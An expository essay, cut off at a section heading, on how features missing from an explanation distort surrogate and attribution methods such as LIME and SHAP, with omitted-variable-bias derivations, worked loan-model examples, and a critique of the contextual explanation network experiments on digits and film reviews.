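# How missing features distort explanations of machine learning models

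## Surrogate explanations, attributions and what it means for a feature to be missing

Banks, hospitals and courts use many black box machine learning models. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two reasons why a model can be a black box: it may be too complicated for any person to follow, or the company that owns it may keep it secret. Explainable machine learning tries to describe such models from the outside, in terms that people understand. Whoever builds the explanation can use only the terms available to them. If the model depends on something else, the explanation will omit that dependence or attribute its effect to another feature, and a reader may have no way to tell.

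Suppose a bank has trained a model on past loans to predict the probability that a new applicant will default. This is the black-box model, the model to be explained. Its inputs might be thousands of raw account transactions, but an applicant whom the bank turns down wants a reason in terms of income, card debt, missed payments or time in their current job. These are interpretable features, which are quantities that people understand, and they need not be the same as the model's inputs.

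An explanation in these terms usually takes one of two forms. A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate the black-box model, either for all applicants (a global surrogate) or for applicants similar to a particular one (a local surrogate). An attribution is a number assigned to a feature, such as missed payments or debt, to indicate how much it contributed to the model's output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that a surrogate produces predictions that one can compare with the model's, whereas a list of attributions alone does not. The two forms overlap in practice because the weights of a linear surrogate often serve as attributions.

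### How LIME builds an explanation

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a widely used method for building local surrogates. LIME only requires sending inputs to the model and collecting the outputs, so it needs no access to the model's internals. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes in detail the version for tables of data, which suits the bank. For one applicant, it works as follows.

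1. Perturb the input. LIME cuts the range of each feature into bins, four by default, and invents a few thousand applicants by picking a bin at random for each feature and drawing a value inside it.
2. Query the model. The bank's model returns a probability of default for every invented applicant.
3. Weight the samples by closeness. Invented applicants who resemble the real one count for a lot, and very different ones for almost nothing.
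4. Fit a sparse linear model. LIME recodes each invented applicant as a row of ones and zeros, with a one wherever the value falls in the same bin as the real applicant's. In the original paper it then selects a handful of features with the Lasso (a form of regression that pushes weak weights to exactly zero) and fits their weights by least squares.
5. Read the weights. A weight of 0.12 on missed payments would mean that, near this applicant, having a missed-payment count in her bin rather than in another adds about 12 percentage points to the predicted probability.

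In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g).$$

Here $f$ is the black-box model, $x$ the real applicant, $z$ an invented one and $z'$ the same invented applicant recoded as ones and zeros. The closeness weight is $\pi_x(z)=\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. The first term is a squared error weighted by closeness. The second, $\Omega(g)$, penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite for any surrogate with more than $K$ features, and they set $K$ to 10 in their tests. LIME therefore deliberately leaves some features out to keep the explanation short.

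The explanation depends on the choice of $\sigma$. If it is very large, the surrogate has to imitate the model everywhere, which a straight line usually cannot do. If it is very small, only samples in the same bins as the applicant count, so every row is all ones and the surrogate has no variation to fit. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that when the black-box model is itself linear, LIME's weights are on average proportional to the model's slopes. They also proved that an unlucky setting can make an important feature vanish from the explanation. A weight compares samples inside the applicant's bin with samples outside it, and if the outside samples lie evenly above and below, their effects cancel. Some attribution error can therefore arise even when no feature is missing.

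*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. The method takes the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output, and divides it among the features according to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings.

### Three ways for a feature to be missing

Sometimes the model uses a feature that the explanation cannot include. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". LIME explains image classifiers by the presence or absence of patches of the picture, which cannot represent the sepia tone. The bank's model might likewise have learned a pattern in the timing of cash withdrawals, while the explanation uses only income, debt, missed payments and time in the job. The part of the withdrawal pattern that correlates with debt will then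 appear as extra weight on debt (statisticians call this omitted-variable bias), and the rest will remain as an unexplained residual.

A different problem arises when the feature was never in the model or the data. The applicant's employer may be about to close, which matters a great deal for repayment, but the bank doesn't record this. An explanation can then describe the model perfectly and still leave out something decisive about the loan. Rudin observes that high-stakes decisions often involve such considerations, and that with a black box it is hard to judge how much they should change the estimated risk. A bank may also deliberately leave out a feature such as ethnicity. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) notes that a linear model can still depend implicitly on an excluded sensitive feature through correlated features.

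Finally, a feature can be missing because an explanation method has temporarily removed it to measure its contribution. LIME does this by deleting a word from a text or painting a patch of an image grey. The loan model has no obvious blank value for income, because it expects a number, and entering zero would describe an applicant with no income rather than one whose income is unknown. Lundberg and Lee remark that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing values, so SHAP substitutes an average over possible values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count the meaning of "absent" among the often undisclosed choices built into attribution methods, and conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

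The same difficulty comes up when an applicant leaves a box on the form empty and the bank fills it with an estimate. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data*, found that the method used to fill gaps changes the attributions, and that the method with the lowest prediction error does not necessarily give the most accurate attributions.

### Fidelity, explanation error and attribution error

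Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match those of the black-box model. One can measure it as the share of applicants for whom both give the same decision, as the average squared difference between their outputs, or as $R^2$, the proportion of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces (1 is a perfect match). Subhash and colleagues found that different papers use the same term for different quantities, and "fidelity" sometimes means what others call robustness.

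A fidelity score also depends on where one measures it. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, trained a small neural network on an artificial two-dimensional problem and fitted local surrogates at 50 points where the network was close to undecided. The average squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood of a point but 0.109 in its immediate vicinity, the region the explanation was meant to describe. Only 4.3% of the test samples fell that close, so they barely affected the overall average.

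Explanation error is how often, or how far, the explanation's own prediction is wrong. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure it against two targets, the true outcome and the black-box model's output. They also show how to score lists of attributions, by turning them into curves and adding up the average effect of each feature value. Low error against the model's output means high fidelity, but an explanation with high fidelity can still predict the true outcome much less well than the model does. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate matched the network with an $R^2$ of 0.92. On the actual costs it reached only 0.67, against 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression trained directly on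 the costs. Most of the network's output was linear, but the surrogate lost the part that made the network more accurate than a simple model.

Attribution error is the gap between the importance an explanation gives a feature and the feature's actual importance in the model. An explanation can assign importance to a feature the model does not use, or omit one that it does. Measuring these errors requires knowing which features the model depends on, which nobody knows for a true black box, so researchers test explanation methods on transparent models. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify product reviews, restricted so that no prediction depended on more than ten words. LIME recovered over 90% of those words on average. This is a good result, but the score does not count words that LIME named wrongly, and every word the models used was available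 to the explanation.

### Perfect fidelity with the wrong feature

High fidelity looks like evidence that the attributions are right too. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), for example, treats it as a sign that the explanation is a trustworthy representation of the model's local behaviour. Two lines of algebra are enough to show that this does not follow. Let $x_1$ be the salary an applicant writes on the form and $x_2$ the salary paid into her account, both on the same standardised scale, and suppose that the two are equal for every applicant in the bank's records. The model uses only the form, and the surrogate only the account:

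$$f(x_1,x_2)=0.3-0.1\,x_1$$
$$g(x_1,x_2)=0.3-0.1\,x_2$$

The surrogate's outputs match the model's on every record, so its fidelity is perfect and the explanation error against true defaults equals the model's own error. Yet the surrogate attributes the outputs entirely to a feature the model doesn't use, instead of the one it does.

The mistake shows up for an applicant with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$, for whom the model returns 0.2 and the surrogate 0.3. LIME generates such applicants because it draws each feature separately, but this means it also tests the model on cases that may not occur. In measurements of breast tumours, where radius and perimeter are almost perfectly correlated, Burger found that perturbing features separately put 66% of samples in regions where real cases are rare, compared with 12% when the perturbations preserved the correlation.

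If $x_1$ is withheld from the explanation, a surrogate fitted to the bank's records can use only $x_2$. It gives $x_2$ the full weight of −0.1 and matches the model exactly. If one instead perturbs $x_2$ alone and leaves the rest of the form unchanged, the model's output does not change, and a surrogate with no features also matches it exactly. Both surrogates have perfect fidelity, so the fidelity score does not reveal that $x_1$ is missing.

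Something similar happens with real data, though less tidily. Burger used LIME to explain a model of census data 250 times, shuffling the samples LIME learns from to break the links between features. The top-ranked feature changed in 16% to 20% of cases, while the squared error against the model's output stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Some of those changes are noise, since drawing a fresh sample alone changed the top feature in 8% of cases, and the experiment cannot show which ranking was right. For language models, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that models with similar predictions can differ sharply in which parts of the input caused those predictions. Rudin had earlier made the general point that an explanation model performing almost identically to the black box "might use completely different features".

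Chen and colleagues trained a model on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict default. They then simulated each applicant changing up to ten features to their average values, in the order the attributions suggested. Predicted risk fell far more when the attributions credited only the features the model used than when they also credited correlated features. An applicant who follows the second kind of attribution may spend a year improving her account balance without changing the prediction, because the model doesn't use that feature.

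Suppose someone withholds a random tenth of the features from an explanation, then a fifth, then half. Each of the three measures may worsen gradually, which engineers call graceful degradation, or hold up for a while and then worsen suddenly. The user may not notice, because some measures are harder to check than others. Anyone who can query the model can estimate fidelity, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest presenting that estimate along with the explanation. Error against the true outcome becomes known once the loans have ended. Only someone who can inspect the model's internals can check attribution error.

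## A linear model explained with some of its inputs withheld

If the bank's model were a weighted sum of its inputs, we could work out on paper how withholding some of them changes an explanation. Few black-box models are this simple, but with a linear model we can calculate both the attribution error and the fidelity, and see how they change together.

### Where the withheld weight goes

Suppose the model computes a risk score $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ from two features, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $\rho$ between them. The explanation can use only $x_1$. Someone fits a surrogate $g=b\,x_1$ by least squares to the model's scores on a large set of real records. Its weight is

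$$b=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x_1,f)}{\mathrm{Var}(x_1)}=w_1+\rho\,w_2.$$

The first term is the correct weight of $x_1$. The second is the omitted-variable bias, which is the weight of the withheld feature $x_2$ multiplied by the slope from regressing $x_2$ on $x_1$. The bias is zero if the model doesn't use $x_2$ or if $x_2$ is uncorrelated with $x_1$.

The same calculation works for any number of features. Write $A$ for the available features, $M$ for the missing ones and $\Sigma$ for the table of covariances between them. The fitted weights are then

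$$b_A=w_A+\Sigma_{AA}^{-1}\Sigma_{AM}\,w_M.$$

The matrix $\Sigma_{AA}^{-1}\Sigma_{AM}$ contains the least-squares weights for predicting each missing feature from the available ones. *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) traces the formula to a 1938 paper by the statistician William Cochran. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, summarize it as the omitted variable's "impact times its imbalance" and point out that it holds whether or not the weights have any causal meaning. It therefore also applies to a surrogate fitted by least squares to imitate a model.

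Omitted variable bias also affects nonlinear models. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) considers an outcome that is the sum of two effects, one from a network's inputs and one from an omitted variable. It proves that the best fit using the inputs alone equals the inputs' own effect plus the part of the omitted variable's effect that the inputs can predict. Its example is a network that predicts alcohol misuse from brain scans. Sex is correlated with misuse for social reasons, so a network that can infer sex from a scan gives a higher probability of misuse to any male-looking brain, even one with no sign of the disorder. In the paper's simulations, this error did not go away with more training data.

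### A better fit with a worse weight

Suppose the bank's score is $f=2x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ is missed payments and $x_2$ is the pattern of cash withdrawals, and the surrogate is fitted without $x_2$. If the two inputs are uncorrelated, the surrogate gives missed payments the correct weight of 2. If each input also has variance 1, the score's variance is $4+1=5$ and the surrogate reproduces 4 of it, so $R^2$ is 0.80.

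With a correlation of 0.5, the weight becomes 2.5. The variance of the score is now 7 and the surrogate accounts for $2.5^2=6.25$ of it, so $R^2$ rises to 0.89. The fit improves because missed payments now partly predict withdrawals, but this also makes the surrogate's weight 25% too large. Over all possible correlations, $R^2$ for this model never falls below 0.75, while the fitted weight ranges from 1 to 3.

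In a second, more serious example, the missing feature reverses the sign of a weight. Let $f=x_1-2.5x_2$, where $x_1$ is the size of the loan and $x_2$ is income. Larger loans raise the risk and higher incomes lower it. People with higher incomes also take out larger loans, with a correlation of 0.8. When income is withheld from the explanation, the weight of loan size is $1-2.5\times0.8=-1$, which has the right size but the wrong sign. An applicant who reads this explanation would conclude that borrowing more makes her a safer customer. The low $R^2$ of 0.31 should make a careful reader cautious, but it doesn't show that the sign is reversed. At a correlation of 0.4, the weight would be exactly zero, and loan size would seem not to matter.

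Such cancellation can also occur by design. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, describe a model that predicts epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to correct for noise. In the simplest version, the first sensor records signal plus noise, $x_1=s+d$, the second records only the noise, $x_2=d$, and the model subtracts the second from the first. If $x_1$ is withheld, the weight of $x_2$ goes from −1 to 0, because the noise alone has no relation to the signal. Gjølbye et al. would prefer the 0, because the probe's reading contains no information about epilepsy and they count any importance given to it as a false positive. But −1 correctly describes the model, since changing the probe's reading changes the output.

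All these errors arise only when the surrogate is fitted to samples in which the features are correlated. LIME's samples don't have this correlation, so in the second example a linear surrogate fitted to them would give loan size its correct weight of +1. One could also hold income fixed and vary only the loan. But both methods require querying the model and supplying values for the withheld feature. An auditor who has only a file of past scores can do neither, and has to fit the surrogate to the correlated data in the file.

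### Random subsets of many equal features

With more features, we can ask how quickly an explanation gets worse as features are withheld. Suppose the model adds up $d$ features, each with weight 1 and variance 1, and every pair has the same correlation $r \ge 0$. Only $k$ of the features, picked at random, are available.

By symmetry the surrogate gives each available feature the same weight $b$. Least squares leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with every available feature, so each of them must have the same covariance with the surrogate as with the model:

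$$b\,\bigl(1+(k-1)r\bigr)=1+(d-1)r,\qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\frac{1+(d-1)r}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

The variance of the model's output is $d(1+(d-1)r)$ and that of the surrogate is $b^2k(1+(k-1)r)$. Dividing the second by the first gives

$$R^2=\frac{k\,\bigl(1+(d-1)r\bigr)}{d\,\bigl(1+(k-1)r\bigr)}=\frac{k}{d}\,b.$$

Since the true weight is 1, $b$ is also the factor by which the explanation exaggerates each available feature. The surrogate's fidelity equals $b$ times the share of features it has. The table below gives the numbers for ten features. It lists weights only for $r=0.5$ because they are always correct when $r=0$.

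| Features available, of 10 | $R^2$ if $r=0$ | $R^2$ if $r=0.5$ | Fitted weight if $r=0.5$ (true weight 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 3.67 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 5.50 |

$R^2$ falls gradually in both columns as features are withheld. Without correlation, the decline is linear. With correlation, $R^2$ barely falls until most of the features are gone, but the weights move away from their true values well before then. With half the features withheld, $R^2$ is still 0.92, but every weight is 83% too large. This gap between fidelity and the accuracy of the weights is wider in models with more features. If the model had a thousand features instead of ten, an explanation using only two of them would still have an $R^2$ of 0.67, but each weight would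 be 334 times its true value.

Withholding features distorts the sizes of the weights more than their ranking. When all correlations are equal, the surrogate adds the same amount to the weight of every available feature, so the ranking from highest to lowest stays correct. But a feature that the model ignores gets the same addition, which makes it look as if the model used it. Real features have unequal correlations, which can change the ranking too.

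### Random subsets and the most important features

When the weights are equal, withholding features at random also gives the same $R^2$ as keeping the best ones. If the features are uncorrelated but have different weights, $R^2$ is the available features' share of the total squared weight. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) shows that this share is still $k/d$ on average for a random subset, and contrasts this with "prescient" selection, which takes the features with the largest weights first. One of its examples has a hundred features, with the squared weight of the $j$-th proportional to $1/j^2$. Ten random features then account for 10% of the total on average, while the ten with the largest weights account for 95%.

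Hardly any subset captures close to that average of 10%. The largest feature alone holds 61% of the squared weight. One random subset in ten includes it and captures about 65%, while the other nine capture about 4% each. Average fidelity would decline smoothly as more features were withheld, but each individual explanation would lose most of its fidelity when that one feature was withheld. Belkin and colleagues prove a bound on how far a subset can differ from the average, and the bound is tight only when no single weight is large. Explanations therefore degrade gradually under random withholding mostly when the model spreads its reliance over many features.

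Keeping the most important feature also limits the omitted-variable bias, because the omitted features have less weight for it to absorb. In the first example, with a correlation of 0.5, keeping $x_1$ gives an $R^2$ of 0.89 and a weight 25% too large, while keeping $x_2$ gives an $R^2$ of 0.57 and a weight of 2, twice the true one. But this approach requires knowing which features are important before choosing them, and an explanation built from whatever features are available may not include the most important ones.

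Everything so far assumes plenty of samples. With few samples, a surrogate can get worse as it gains features. Belkin and colleagues give a formula for the expected squared error, which can be applied to a hundred equally scaled, uncorrelated features with forty samples and a little noise. Using no features gives an error of 1.04. Using twenty random features raises it to 1.72, because forty samples are too few to estimate twenty weights well. The error becomes infinite at about forty features, then falls to 0.67 with all hundred. A method such as LIME avoids this problem because it can query the model thousands of times to fit ten weights, but an auditor with a few dozen records may run into it.

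### When each feature alone explains nothing

In a weighted sum, each feature makes its own contribution to the output. The product $f=x_1x_2$ lacks this property. If each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability and $x_2$ is withheld, the output is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the value of $x_1$, so the best prediction is always zero. The surrogate's weight and $R^2$ are therefore both 0. Withholding $x_1$ instead gives the same result.

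A more flexible surrogate that uses $x_1$ alone would not help. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of $R^2$ that measures how much of the variation the best possible function of a feature could reproduce. This $R^2$ is also zero for $x_1$ alone. With both features, a surrogate that can multiply them matches the model perfectly, while a linear one still explains nothing.

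The same reasoning gives two further cases for ten independent inputs of this kind. If the model multiplies all ten together, fidelity is zero for every subset short of the full set, so withholding a single feature destroys the explanation at once. If the model instead adds up the products of all pairs, a surrogate that may use products reproduces the pairs for which both members are available, and

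$$R^2=\frac{k(k-1)}{d(d-1)}.$$

With nine of the ten features, the value is 0.80. It falls to 0.62 with eight and 0.22 with five. The decline is still gradual, but much faster than the straight-line decline for a sum of uncorrelated features.

The complete failure depends on the inputs being perfectly balanced. If $x_2$ were +1 in 90% of cases, $x_1$ alone would get a weight of 0.8 and an $R^2$ of 0.64. This explanation looks respectable, but it has the wrong sign for the other 10% of cases. A local explanation that holds $x_2$ fixed at its actual value correctly gives $x_1$ a weight of +1 for one applicant and −1 for another. But if the reader cannot see $x_2$, two applicants who look identical receive opposite explanations.

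### How strong would a withheld feature have to be?

In practice nobody can put the withheld feature into the formula, because nobody has it. Sensitivity analysis turns the question round and calculates how strong the feature would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Cinelli and Hazlett developed the most convenient form of it for social scientists, who worry about unmeasured causes. In terms of a surrogate, their version of the bias formula is

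$$|\text{bias}|=\frac{s_f}{s_x}\sqrt{\frac{R_f^2\,R_x^2}{1-R_x^2}}.$$

Here $x$ is the feature whose weight is in question. $R_f^2$ is the share of the surrogate's residual that the withheld feature would explain, and $R_x^2$ is the share it would explain of the variation in $x$ that the other available features leave unexplained. $s_f$ is the standard deviation of the surrogate's residual, and $s_x$ is the standard deviation of the unexplained part of $x$. Anyone can calculate these two from the fitted surrogate. $R_f^2$ and $R_x^2$ are unknown, but both lie between 0 and 1 whatever the withheld feature's units. The formula also gives an upper limit for several withheld features acting together, including non-linear combinations of them.

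Cinelli and Hazlett suggest reporting two numbers. The first, the robustness value, is the strength at which a withheld feature would bring the weight to zero if $R_x^2$ and $R_f^2$ were equal. It is 0.48 in the loan-size example. The second is the $R_x^2$ that would bring the weight to zero in the extreme scenario where the withheld feature explains the entire residual, so $R_f^2=1$. It equals the share of the output's variation that $x$ alone explains after the other available features, which is 0.31 in the example. The actual $R_x^2$ is $0.8^2=0.64$, more than enough to reverse the sign.

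The extreme scenario is the realistic one for a surrogate. A social scientist can assume that some of the unexplained variation is due to chance, but a deterministic model has no random variation. Anything a linear surrogate of such a model fails to reproduce comes from withheld features or from curves and interactions that the surrogate cannot represent. If the surrogate has only one feature, the threshold equals its $R^2$, so high fidelity offers some protection against a reversed sign. In the missed-payments example, the threshold is 0.89 and the actual value is 0.25. High fidelity does not protect the size of the weight in this way, and with several correlated features, a surrogate can have high fidelity while each feature's threshold is low.

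The data cannot show whether such a strong feature could exist, so analysts have to judge that themselves. Cinelli and Hazlett give the example of a survey from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages held more favourable attitudes to peace. The robustness value was 13.9% and the extreme-scenario threshold was 2.2%. They compared these values with the strength of gender, which they argue was probably the main visible reason for being targeted within a village. An unmeasured variable as strong as gender would explain at most 12% of the remaining variation in attitudes and 1% of that in injury, which is too little to remove the effect.

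This kind of comparison works only if the benchmark is one of the strongest variables. A weak benchmark makes any result look robust, so Cinelli and Hazlett decline to name a robustness value that would count as safe. Omitting a variable also distorts how strong the observed ones appear. In a simulation where the true effect was zero and the omitted variable was exactly as strong as the observed one, the usual informal comparison implied a remaining effect of 0.31, while their corrected calculation gave zero.

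Some methods also assume that the omitted variables are uncorrelated with the observed control variables. This assumption fits explanations poorly, since correlation between features is what causes the bias. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) analyzes the case where the omitted variables and controls are correlated.

How robust a result seems to omitted variables can depend on how robustness is measured. Economists often use a measure proposed by Emily Oster, which compares how strongly the unobserved and the observed variables are related to the variable of interest. *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* (Masten and Poirier, 2022) reanalyses a study of social capital and the rise of the Nazi party. By Oster's measure, the omitted variables would have to be 32 times as important as the observed ones to make the effect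 zero, but a ratio of 0.586 was enough to make it negative. This is possible because the same ratio can be compatible with several values of the effect, so the estimate can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero. Masten and Poirier prove that, without a further limit on the size of the bias, a ratio of 1 is always enough to allow a reversal. For someone reading an explanation, a reversed sign is usually a worse error than a reported effect that is really zero.

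For nonlinear models, Chernozhukov and colleagues derive a similar formula with one more factor, the correlation between the errors that the omission causes in the two regressions. Withholding a strong feature may cause no bias if this correlation is zero. Suppose the model computes $x_1+x_2$, where $x_2$ follows a standard normal distribution and $x_1$ is its square. Although the withheld $x_2$ determines $x_1$, a surrogate that uses only $x_1$ gives $x_1$ the right weight, with an $R^2$ of 0.67. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) adapts these bounds to text, where any numerical summary of a passage omits some of its wording. A fuller summary omits less but makes it harder to find comparable passages that differ only in the property under study.

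These bounds cover averages such as the mean effect of a treatment, but not common importance scores such as SHAP, as Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2025) note in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*. Their own method, UNIVERSE, bounds the importance a feature would have in the best possible predictor of the outcome if nothing were missing. It collects every model of a given type that predicts nearly as well as the best one and records the range of the feature's importance across them. On credit data from the company FICO, the percentage of an applicant's accounts that carry a balance seemed important when it was the only feature, but stopped being clearly important as others were added. An external risk score stayed important however many of the recorded features they included. But the data lack income and other features. The best model was right 71% of the time, and when Donnelly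 and colleagues allowed models that were right 68% of the time, some did not use the risk score. They conclude that a more interpretable feature could easily replace the risk score.

To get these bounds, the analyst has to supply two numbers. One limits how badly a model could predict if it were correct only for people with one particular value of the missing feature. The other limits how much a feature's importance could differ between such groups and everyone else. In tests on four partly artificial datasets, the bounds contained the true importance at least 80% of the time, as intended. However, Donnelly and colleagues had constructed the missing feature themselves and gave the method the correct values of both numbers, which a bank that has never recorded income would have to guess.

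## Handwritten digits and film reviews explained from random subsets of features

We can calculate the effect of missing features for a linear model, but for image and text classifiers we have to measure it. In *Contextual Explanation Networks*, Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017) withheld a random share of the interpretable features of handwritten digits and film reviews, then measured how often the explanation's own prediction was wrong. They compared LIME with their own network, which has to use its explanation to make the prediction. As they withheld more features, the network's error rose, while LIME's stayed almost level. They took this as a sign that LIME's explanations can be meaningless or misleading. That may be true, but LIME's nearly level error is weak evidence for it, because a harmless explanation could produce the same result.

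### A network that outputs a linear model for each input

A contextual explanation network takes two descriptions of the same case. One is the raw input, such as an image, which Al-Shedivat and colleagues call the context $c$. The other is a list of interpretable features, which they call attributes and write as $x$. A neural network, the encoder, turns the context into the weights of a linear model. That linear model then makes the prediction from the attributes:

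$$P(Y=i\mid x,c)=\frac{\exp\,(Wx+b)_i}{\sum_j \exp\,(Wx+b)_j},\qquad (W,b)=\phi(c).$$

Here $\phi$ is the encoder, $W$ has one row of weights per class, and $b$ has one intercept per class. The explanation of a prediction is the pair $(W,b)$, also written $\theta$.

An unrestricted encoder could output an erratic set of weights for every input. To prevent this, the network has a dictionary of $K$ linear models $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$, each with few large weights, and the encoder can only blend them:

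$$\phi(c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(c)\,\theta_k,\qquad \alpha_k(c)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k(c)=1.$$

The dictionary is the same for all inputs, and only the proportions $\alpha_k$ depend on the context. Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary together to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The network is an ordinary linear classifier if the dictionary has a single entry, but it can be as flexible as a deep network if there are many.

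In one of the paper's examples, a network predicts which groups of households in Uganda live below the poverty line. Its encoder receives satellite images, and its linear model uses 65 survey answers. After training, the encoder mostly selected one of two dictionary entries, one more often for urban areas and the other for rural areas. An unreliable water supply had a weight of 0.9 in the urban model and −0.4 in the rural one. The network was right in 81.5% of cases, compared with 75.7% for a single logistic regression on the same survey answers.

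A contextual explanation network, unlike LIME, uses the weights to calculate the prediction, so a strange weight points to a real problem. When Al-Shedivat and colleagues plotted the weights of a network that predicted the survival of seriously ill patients, they noticed a feature that directly recorded death in hospital, and removed it from the data.

### The subsampling and noise tests

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. LIME was used to explain the baseline, a convolutional network that misclassified 0.75% of the test images. The contextual network used the full image as its context. Its attributes were either the 400 pixels of the image shrunk to 20 by 20, or a set of features that summarize the direction of edges in each part of the image. An earlier draft of *Contextual Explanation Networks* lists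 729 of these edge features.

The film review task was to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The reviews came from IMDB, with 25,000 for training and validation and 25,000 for testing. The baseline was an LSTM, a network that processes text word by word. In the final version of the paper, which Al-Shedivat and colleagues published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2020, the reviews' attributes were either the 2,000 most frequent words or scores on 200 topics. With all attributes available, the contextual network had an error of 0.76% on digits using pixels and 0.73% using edges. Its error on reviews was 6.5% using words and 6.2% using topics.

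They then kept only a random subset of the attributes, to imitate the subjective way people pick features for an explanation. They trained the contextual network to predict from this subset, although its encoder still received the whole image or review. LIME explained the baseline using the same subset. The baseline always had its full input, so its accuracy could not change. For both methods, the plots show explanation error measured against the true label.

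In a companion test, they kept all the attributes but added Gaussian noise to them. At the noisiest setting for digits, the noise had a thousand times the power of the signal. Again, the baseline received clean inputs, and only the explanations used the noisy attributes.

The results are shown as curves, without a table of values. The contextual network's error rose with the noise and roughly in proportion to the share of attributes withheld. LIME's error stayed close to the baseline's in both tests, even when the attributes were almost pure noise. A short companion paper, *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2018), reports the same pattern. Both papers conclude that LIME overfits, so it might produce an absurd explanation for a valid model. They argue that high accuracy in a contextual network, by contrast, indicates that the chosen attributes carry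 a meaningful signal.

### How a surrogate can be right without useful features

Neither paper explains how LIME manages to match the baseline with such poor attributes. There are at least two ways it could happen.

One is the intercept, $b$. *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* writes LIME's surrogate as $g(x)=b+w\cdot x$, with a new $b$ and $w$ for each input, but does not discuss what $b$ can do alone. If the baseline gives an image a 0.97 probability of being a 7, a surrogate with $b=0.97$ and every weight equal to zero reproduces this output exactly without using any attribute. If LIME did the same for all 10,000 test images, it would make exactly the baseline's mistakes. A global surrogate has only one intercept per class, so without useful attributes it would predict the same digit for every image and be wrong about 90% of the time.

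In practice, LIME fits the surrogate to many samples around the image, and the intercept has to suit all of them. When few pixels are available and LIME varies only those, the baseline's output hardly changes from sample to sample, so a constant fits nearly all of them. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the surrogate's output at the explained input generally differs somewhat from the model's, even when the model is linear. If the classifier is confident, though, a small difference doesn't necessarily change which class scores highest.

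LIME could also fit the noise itself. With $n$ equally weighted samples and $p$ features of pure Gaussian noise, a least-squares fit with an intercept has an expected $R^2$ of

$$\mathbb{E}[R^2]=\frac{p}{n-1}\qquad (p\le n-1)$$

on the samples used for the fit. Once the intercept has absorbed the average, the outputs can vary in $n-1$ independent directions. The noise features span $p$ directions chosen at random, so on average they capture that share of the variation. This is a standard result about regression, and it doesn't depend on what the model does.

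| Noise features | Expected $R^2$ with 500 samples | Expected $R^2$ with 5,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

LIME gives more weight to samples closer to the input being explained, so the effective sample size $n$ may be much smaller than the number of samples it draws. The surrogate's good fit disappears on new samples. With 400 noise features and 500 samples, its expected squared error on a new sample is about five times the error from always predicting the average.

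The intercept explains why LIME's curve is level in both the noise test and the subsampling test. Overfitting of this kind might contribute in the noise test, where all 400 pixels remain, but it cannot explain the result in the subsampling test. Withholding features leaves fewer of them to overfit with, as the table shows, so if overfitting had been keeping LIME's error low, the error should have risen as the subsets got smaller.

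The two mechanisms give the reader very different explanations. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME on a model that used only two of ten features, with 10,000 samples each time, and the eight irrelevant features received weights close to zero. If LIME behaved like this on the noisy digits, its explanation would consist of an intercept and a list of negligible weights, which would be correct because the noise has no effect on the baseline. With too few samples, LIME would put large weights on meaningless features and mislead the reader. Al-Shedivat and colleagues plot the errors but not the weights, and they don't report the number of samples or the width of LIME's neighbourhood, so the curves are compatible with either outcome.

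### Is a level curve a defect?

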